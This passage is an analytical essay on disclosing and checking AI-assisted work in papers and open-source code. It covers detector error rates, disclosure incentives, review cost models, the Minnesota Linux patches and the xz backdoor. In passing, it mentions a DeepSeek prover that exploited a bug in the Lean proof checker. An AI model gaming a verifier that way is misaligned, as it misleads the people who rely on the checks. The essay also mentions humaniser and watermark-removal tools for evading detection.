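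These gaps don't measure dishonesty, because He and Bu's method had trouble distinguishing text that AI wrote from a person's text that AI had polished, and many journals don't require authors to disclose polishing. The Scientist reports that suspected AI text was about as common in journals with AI policies as in those without, but a policy that only asks for disclosure gives authors no reason to use AI less. The near absence of disclosure statements is better evidence that the policies weren't working.

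### Software that guesses

The best current detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote alone. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages by well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, though with a sample of this size, their true rate of wrongly flagging such text could still be up to about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. When an AI model imitated a particular scientist's style, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the passages.

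An author who gets AI help with their English and does nothing to hide it is much more likely to face an accusation than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After a model reworked the prose of each abstract, the detectors flagged 38% to 80%, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers then put the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, they flagged fewer than 4%.

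False alarms probably don't fall evenly either. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of those authors may have used AI, but theologians seem unlikely to have used it 13 times as often as chemists. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on papers that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. They didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so their results are mainly a reason not to pick a free detector without testing it.

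The way people interpret an AI detector's results can make false alarms more common. GPTZero sometimes returns "mixed" or reports low confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that treating all such results as AI use made false alarms about ten times as common.

Detectors for code have similar problems. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), the highest false-alarm rate for any programming language was about ten times the overall rate. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used detectors to estimate the share of AI code in active projects from 2021 to 2025, and the estimates fell. Programmers took up AI tools during those years, so I suspect the detectors were missing newer AI code.

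A referee would often learn little about where a proof came from, even with a perfect detector of AI-written text. The detector would find nothing if a mathematician got the proof from a model but wrote it up herself, and it might flag her paper if she found the proof herself but had a model correct her English.

### Traces and signatures

Coding agents often label their own work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified AI-written commits in 6,699 repositories by looking for agents' account names, email addresses and the "Co-authored-by" lines that agents add to commit messages. Such a line is good evidence that somebody used AI, since few people have a reason to fake one. It doesn't show how much the AI did, because people sometimes make all the substantive changes in a pull request labelled as agent-written.

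The absence of a trace is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no such line is left when a developer accepts suggestions inside an editor or commits changes that AI wrote on the developer's own computer. Developers can also delete the line, and one of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected tells contributors not to use it.

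The nearest equivalent in papers is a leftover chatbot phrase. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed a collection of published articles that still contained such phrases. This method catches only authors who didn't read their own paper carefully.

A signed record is harder to fake than an author's own report. Software attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and anyone can later confirm which key signed it and that the file hasn't changed since. An AI company could sign a log of how many attempts its model made at a proof, so readers who trust the company wouldn't have to rely on the author for the number. But a developer's signature on a commit shows only whose key signed it, and the developer may have signed an agent's code. An author can also paste a model's output into a new file without the record, so a missing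 record doesn't show that the work was done without AI, even though a signed one can show that a file came from an AI system.

Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a model builds into its wording, survive copying but not thorough rewriting. Pollak reports that a developer has published a tool that removes them by having another model reword the text. EU rules on watermarking stop AI companies from marketing such tools but do not restrict independent tools.

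### When does it pay to disclose?

So an author who hides AI use probably won't be caught, and many have a reason to hide it. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because others might judge them for it.

Let $s$ be the cost of disclosing, in hours the author spends on the extra scrutiny that follows. Let $r$ be the chance of getting caught after hiding AI use, and $L$ the penalty, also in hours. An author who cares only about these costs will disclose if

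$$s < rL$$

If authors who hide their AI use face a 5% chance of getting caught and a penalty equivalent to 100 hours of work, disclosing is in their interest only if it takes less than five hours. Suppose a journal required a formal proof from everyone who disclosed, and the proof took 40 hours. Authors would then be better off not disclosing unless the chance of getting caught rose above 40% or the penalty rose above 800 hours.

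Scrutiny also takes some authors more time than others, which can make the label misleading. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers. Sixty involved no AI, and three of them (5%) are faulty. Another 20 come from authors who used AI carefully and could answer a referee's questions in two hours. One of these is faulty. The last 20 come from authors who never checked the model's output, and close scrutiny would take them 20 hours each. Seven of these are faulty.

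With a threshold of five hours, only the careful users disclose. One of the 20 labelled papers is faulty (5%), compared with ten of the 80 unlabelled ones (12.5%), so a journal that gives labelled papers extra scrutiny is applying it to the group with the lower fault rate. If the journal makes the scrutiny harsher, so that even careful users would lose six hours, they stop disclosing too, and no papers are labelled. The journal has 11 faulty papers whatever it does, but a rule that lets referees check unlabelled work less carefully makes it easier for faulty unlabelled papers to get through.

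Real authors consider more than hours. Disclosure in mathematics rose from 4% to about half in seven months, and it seems unlikely that a growing fear of getting caught was the reason. Some people disclose because they are honest, and admitting AI use becomes less embarrassing once many colleagues have done it, which lowers $s$ in the model.

Experiments with human reviewers have produced conflicting results on how much disclosure harms an author's reputation. AI systems now review papers too, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) showed them identical papers with different statements about AI use. They had no detectable bias against AI assistance, but every reviewer gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. In a simulation where one AI reviewer made the decision, the significant penalties for disclosing an AI agent's work led the reviewer to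 reject 8 to 18 of every 100 papers it would otherwise have accepted. If a rejection takes up 100 hours of an author's time, an author who discloses loses 8 to 18 hours on average, well above the five-hour threshold. The author could avoid this penalty by describing the agent's work as assistance, which is harder to detect than saying nothing.

### Changing the incentives

One response is to promise not to penalize disclosure. Deno, another system for running JavaScript, tells contributors that there is no penalty for using AI tools, in a policy that Hora and Robbes quote. This lowers $s$, but it also means the label can't lead to much extra checking. Reviewers could still use the label to check different things in the same amount of time. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an AI agent project, want disclosure for this reason, "so reviewers know what to look for".

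Journals could instead punish hiding AI use more severely. A penalty of 1,000 hours would make disclosure worthwhile as long as it took no more than 50 hours. But if a detector wrongly flagged authors who used no AI 1% of the time, each of them would face an expected loss of ten hours, and some might claim to have used AI to be safe.

arXiv has a penalty that mostly avoids this problem. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. The offence is failing to check, so the rule gives authors little reason to disclose AI use. It does give them a reason to read their own papers, which matters more to readers.

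Asking every author for evidence of understanding removes the reason to hide AI use, because authors face the same questions whether or not they disclose it. This approach also fits the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which reviewers did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a pull request. In the example of 100 papers, answering the questions would take a lot of work for the 20 careless authors but not for most of the others.

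Conversations with authors would burden reviewers too. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 42 papers that Kretschmer handled for SODA would have taken 14 hours. The submissions were also anonymous, so somebody would have had to arrange the calls without revealing names. Written questions take less time, but an author can paste them into a chatbot.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI, but still have authors disclose what the tools did. Because disclosure wouldn't raise the standard, authors would have less reason to hide their AI use and should report it more accurately. Researchers could then use those reports to find out whether AI work fails more often. As with other source-neutral rules, the drawback is that careful authors have to meet a standard set for careless ones.

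### What does the label mean when most work is mixed?

A yes-or-no label for AI use becomes less useful as more authors use AI. Suppose that 20% of papers made with AI are faulty, compared with 5% of the rest. If half of all authors use AI, learning that a paper's author did so raises the estimated chance of a fault from 12.5% to 20%. If 90% use it, the estimate rises only from 18.5% to 20%.

A statement that the authors used no AI would then be the informative one, because it would lower the chance to 5%. Six of the 152 papers in De Bie's sample included this statement. No detector, trace or signature can prove it true, and if journals did less checking of papers that included it, more authors would falsely claim to have used no AI.

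A more detailed label could still help, but current ones often describe the least important uses of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure was most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, developed theory or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it had made a paper easier to read. Yet in their disclosure statements at EMNLP and ICLR, authors most often mentioned polishing text and editing code. In 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements, they did not say that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

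The rules are partly to blame because they often leave unclear what authors should report. Mohapatra and Pruthi looked at the policies of four major computer science societies, and none specified what details a statement should give. Many software projects ask contributors to report only "significant" or "meaningful" use, and leave them to decide what that covers. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), a study of students' code, separates naming an AI tool from saying what it made. Reviewers need the second kind of information to know which parts to check.

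De Bie recommends that mathematicians state which model they used, for which section or theorem, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. If they disclose that a model proved Lemma 4 and a co-author then checked it line by line, a referee can start with Lemma 4 and ask that co-author about it. Such detail would be useful even if every paper included it. The publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of 2026. Nearly everyone may soon give the same answer when asked only whether they used AI, so it would be better to ask what the AI did in each part.

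## Should extra checking follow the source, the stakes or the kind of risk?

Even if an honest author says exactly which functions a model wrote, the maintainer still has to decide whether someone should spend another hour checking them. A project could give all work the same checks, check AI work more, or check more where a fault would do more harm. It could also look for the properties that often lie behind worries about AI: nobody has read the work, nobody takes responsibility for it, it is very large, or a system found it by searching for something that would pass the check.

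### When another check is worth an hour

Let $d$ be the chance that a further check finds a fault if there is one, $H$ the harm the fault would do, and $c$ the cost of the check, with harm and cost both in hours of work. The check is worth doing if

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{passed}) \times d \times H > c$$

The first term, the fault risk, depends partly on the source. Suppose the further check takes one hour and finds 60% of faults:

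| Fault risk | Harm of a fault | Expected saving | Worth an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 hours | 1.2 hours | Yes |
| 0.1% | 200 hours | 0.12 hours | No |
| 1% | 2,000 hours | 12 hours | Yes |
| 0.1% | 2,000 hours | 1.2 hours | Yes |

If a fault would waste 200 hours, the check is worthwhile for any work with a fault risk above about 0.8%. If it would waste 2,000 hours, the threshold is about 0.08%. The source changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two sources' risks.

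Knowing the source may not often change the decision to check. If we treat Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' bug-fix rates as fault risks (3.68% for agent changes and 2.34% for human ones), the one-hour check is worthwhile for agent changes when a fault would cause a loss of more than about 45 hours, and for human changes when the loss would be more than about 71. The source therefore affects the decision only when the loss would be between about 45 and 71 hours. A mistake in a help page might lose one hour and a mistake in a login system thousands, so most changes probably fall outside that range. If the risks were 20% and 2%, the range would be much wider, from about 8 hours to 83.

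### The case for each rule

If every change gets the same checks, nobody has to work out who or what wrote it, and a trusted contributor's mistakes get as much attention as a stranger's. The main objection is that equal checking wastes time. A project with 100 changes a week and 20 spare hours could give each change 12 minutes, which is too short for most useful checks, or spend an hour on each of the 20 riskiest. Defenders can reply that many checks take only a few seconds of computer time and are worth running on nearly everything. But this doesn't help a project decide how to use an expert's time.

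The best argument for checking AI work more is that one model can repeat the same fault in thousands of artifacts. When people discovered that DeepSeek's prover had exploited a bug in Lean, it made sense to recheck that model's proofs before anyone else's. However, "AI" covers many models and ways of using them, and the revert rates Kraishan reported differed widely between agents, so an average for all AI work is a crude guide to any one change. When a maintainer knows nothing else about a stranger's change, that average still seems better than nothing, but the maintainer should stop relying on it once better evidence is available.

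It makes sense to check work according to the harm a fault could cause, because that harm varies much more than the risk of a fault. Reviewers already seem to do roughly this. Rahman and colleagues asked them about revisions that had passed automatic tests. For human-written revisions, 86.2% said they would be likely to accept cleanup without further explanation, and 8.4% said the same of changes to login or security code. For AI-written revisions, the figures were 73.6% and 5.4%. The kind of change affected their answers far more than whether a human or an AI wrote it, though security code may also be easier to get wrong.

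People can misjudge how much harm a change could do. For example, a change to a file-compression library can threaten the security of remote logins, even though the two seem unrelated. Projects can reduce this problem by using software to list everything that depends on a component and by having someone other than the author rate the risk, though they will still miss some connections.

Checking for the properties behind the worry about AI has the advantage that each one suggests a suitable check, and human work can have them too:

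| Property | Human work that has it | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has read it | The output of a script that rewrites thousands of files | Read some randomly chosen parts closely |
| Nobody answers for it | A patch from an anonymous account | Find someone to maintain it before accepting it |
| It is very large | Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture | Split it up or check it by machine |
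| Someone searched for it against the check | The best of 20 analyses of the same data | Use a check that played no part in the search |

Authors can also change these properties, for example by reading the work before they submit it. Lean's developers already exclude AI-made proofs from their malicious class once somebody has reviewed them.

The main objection is that a maintainer often can't see these properties either, since anyone can claim to have read every line. But the size of a change is visible, and a maintainer can soon find out whether anybody answers questions about it. When it's unclear whether anyone has read the work, AI authorship can be a reason to assume that nobody has until someone shows otherwise. The AI label is then still of some use, and careful authors face that assumption only until they show they have read the work.

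### The Minnesota patches

A case from before the current wave of AI-written code shows what happens when people rely on the source. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel under two false names, to test whether reviewers would notice deliberate bugs. According to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), the kernel's developers caught or ignored every invalid patch. They accepted one patch that the researchers had meant to be faulty, but it was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

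In April 2021 another developer at the university posted a faulty patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought the experiment was still going on. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and began re-reviewing everything it had contributed. LWN, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that the new patch had come from an experimental bug-finding tool and was not part of the deception.

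The developers re-reviewed 435 contributions. They judged 349 correct and 39 faulty and still needing repair. Other developers had already fixed or undone another 25. Of the remaining 22, 12 affected code that was no longer in the kernel, nine predated the research group, and one was a faulty patch whose author had asked for its removal. So about 15% of the contributions were faulty when they entered the kernel.

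The re-review was probably worth the effort. If each contribution took an hour to check, the developers spent about 11 hours for every fault that still needed repair, and a kernel bug can easily waste more time than that. But the developers were looking for sabotage, and all 39 faults appear to have been ordinary mistakes. Nobody re-reviewed 435 contributions from other sources for comparison, so we can't tell whether Minnesota's were worse than usual. Many of Minnesota's patches fixed obscure problems, where mistakes may be common whoever writes the code.

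Blocking the university's email addresses would not have stopped the original deception, because the researchers used Gmail accounts. The list of the university's contributions was also incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added a visiting student who had sent four patches from another account.

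When people have sent deliberately bad patches, there is good reason to recheck their earlier work. There is much less reason to recheck their colleagues' work, although the university had some involvement, since its ethics board seems to have exempted the research from review. Machek (2021), a kernel developer who replied to the board's report, objected that nobody at Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021 and that kernel developers were still spreading inaccurate information about this at the end of April.

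The developers reread the university's patches because of their source, but they avoided the mistake of rejecting valid ones for the same reason. Kroah-Hartman had prepared to undo many of the patches. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the kernel developer Ted Ts'o explains that Kroah-Hartman dropped each planned reversal when reviewers found that the original patch was valid.

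### The xz backdoor

Trust based on the source can go wrong too. xz is a file-compression library that many Linux systems use. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and then kept sending useful ones. Other accounts, probably fake, wrote to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, complaining about slow progress and urging him to hand over control. The Intercept (2024) reports that by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly and, as a co-maintainer, did not need anyone's approval. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in.

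Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's earlier changes one by one in notes on the project's website, Tukaani. He marked nearly all of them as fine, though some had small, ordinary bugs. Apart from the backdoor, the only clear sabotage he found was a stray full stop that turned off a security feature. Anyone who had judged Jia Tan by two years of work would have been right about its quality. A good record is evidence that someone makes few mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a patient attacker also needs one.

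Trust in Jia Tan also weakened another check. In early March 2024, a tool that looks for memory errors began reporting problems in the backdoor's code. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that misled people about the cause, then released a new version of the backdoor. People might have looked harder at the code if a stranger had offered the same explanation.

Extra checks on AI work or on newcomers would not have caught somebody who was already a maintainer, but checks based on potential harm might have. Suppose a backdoor in such a widely used library would cause ten million hours of extra work. A one-hour check with a 60% chance of finding it would be worthwhile if the risk of a backdoor were above about one in six million, and no contributor's record can show that the risk is lower.

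But an hour spent reading the public code would not have had a 60% chance of success. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the project's public repository, only in the release files that Jia Tan had made and signed. The rest was hidden in compressed test files that nobody was likely to read closely. A better check would have been to build the program directly from the repository or compare the release files with it. Once automated, either check would take little time, and a project could require it for every release, whoever made it.

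Projects still have to trust some people. Collin was running an unpaid hobby project while dealing with long-term mental health problems, and he needed help. Kernel maintainers are in a similar position. An LWN article quoted by streblo, in *An update on the UMN affair*, says they are too overworked to review every patch properly and have to rely on the people who send the patches. A contributor's record can reasonably affect how long a reviewer spends on a small change, but it shouldn't exempt the contributor from an easy check on something that millions of computers will run.

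### Is it fair to check someone because of a group average?

If 4% of one group's changes are faulty and 2% of another's, extra review of the first group will find more faults per hour, but 96 of every 100 changes it delays will be sound. The people who wrote those sound changes can reasonably object that their work is being delayed because of other people's mistakes.

Extra checking based on source seems easier to justify if the difference between sources is large, better evidence about the individual would be hard to get, and the extra check is a small burden. People should also be able to earn ordinary treatment through their own work. *Anaesthesia*'s rule for trials from seven countries did badly on this, since an honest researcher in Egypt could do nothing to avoid the early request for data.

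A difference between groups may also come from the kind of work they do. Qu (2026) counted bugs in the Linux kernel by employer and found that Intel's developers had introduced the most, largely because they write the most code. They made 8.4% of the changes and introduced about 11% of the bugs. Qu suggests that the remaining difference may come from their work on drivers, the complicated code that controls hardware. If so, reviewing everyone's drivers more closely would work better than reviewing Intel employees' code more closely.

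Judging people by group averages is especially unfair to unusual people. In his thread on standards for Lean proofs, Rute recalls that during his short time as a mathematician he twice saw complete outsiders prove theorems close to his field. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians eventually established that they were correct. Had mathematicians refused to read any work by outsiders, they would have missed both theorems. Still, most outsiders who claim a major result are wrong, so a mathematician with little time can reasonably ask them for more evidence before reading their work.

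The same objection applies to tools, though less strongly. Reading a model's code twice isn't unfair to the model, and people can usually change their tools much more easily than their nationality. But the person who submits the code has to wait for the extra review. If people who write in a second language rely more on AI, a strict rule about AI will delay them more often.

Most reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues did not think fairness required identical treatment. Only 19.2% said they used the same criteria for starting a review whoever wrote the code. In written answers, they tended to see stricter handling as fair when it responded to missing effort or evidence, not to AI use alone. Rahman and colleagues recommend "recoverable access", which means telling contributors what is missing and how to get their work back into review. Contributors whose work is turned away might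 see fairness differently from reviewers.

### Random audits

If a project checks AI work more closely than human work, it will find more faults there even if AI work is no worse. Suppose 4% of both AI and human changes are faulty, but reviewers find 60% of the faults in AI changes and 30% of those in human changes. They will find faults in 2.4% of the AI changes and 1.2% of the human ones. The project might then conclude that AI work is twice as risky and check it even more closely.

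A random audit avoids this. The project picks accepted changes at random from each source, and reviewers who don't know the source spend the same time on each. The results measure how often accepted work contains faults that those reviewers can find. Records of past bug fixes are a poor substitute. Kernel developers can tag a fix with the change that introduced the bug, but LWN calls these tags an inaccurate measure of bugs, because they depend on developers to add them carefully and identify the right change.

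An audit must be larger to detect a smaller difference between sources. If 20% of AI changes and 5% of human changes are faulty, and reviewers find 60% of faults, auditing about 130 changes from each source gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true figures are 4% and 2%, an audit would need about 1,900 from each. Few projects could audit that many, but small differences also change fewer decisions about what to check. Projects that want a more precise answer could pool their audits.

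Audits might also catch or deter some attackers. Removing the malicious files from xz's repository would have meant dropping eight changes. Auditors who checked a random 5% of all changes would have had about a one-in-three chance of picking at least one of those eight. They might still have seen nothing wrong, because the files looked like ordinary test data and the trigger was in the release files, which an audit would also need to cover.

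### How often should a rule about AI change?

An audit result can go out of date quickly. A project that merges 20 AI-written changes a month would need more than six months to collect 130 of them, and its contributors might have moved to a different model by then. Hora and colleagues found that many maintainers revise their AI policies within a year.

How soon a rule goes out of date also depends on the stakes. Suppose AI-written changes start with a 4% risk of a fault, and that risk halves every six months. The one-hour check then stays worthwhile for about 14 months if a fault would waste 200 hours, and for nearly three years if it would waste 2,000. Projects should therefore review their extra checks on low-stakes AI work first.

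The risk could also rise if a new model makes unfamiliar mistakes, or if people respond to better models by giving them harder jobs and reading less of the output. A project could have its AI rule expire after six months unless maintainers find a current reason to renew it, and review the rule sooner if contributors switch to a very different model or an audit gives a surprising result. A requirement that somebody read each change to the login code would need revising less often, because it doesn't depend on how good this year's models are.
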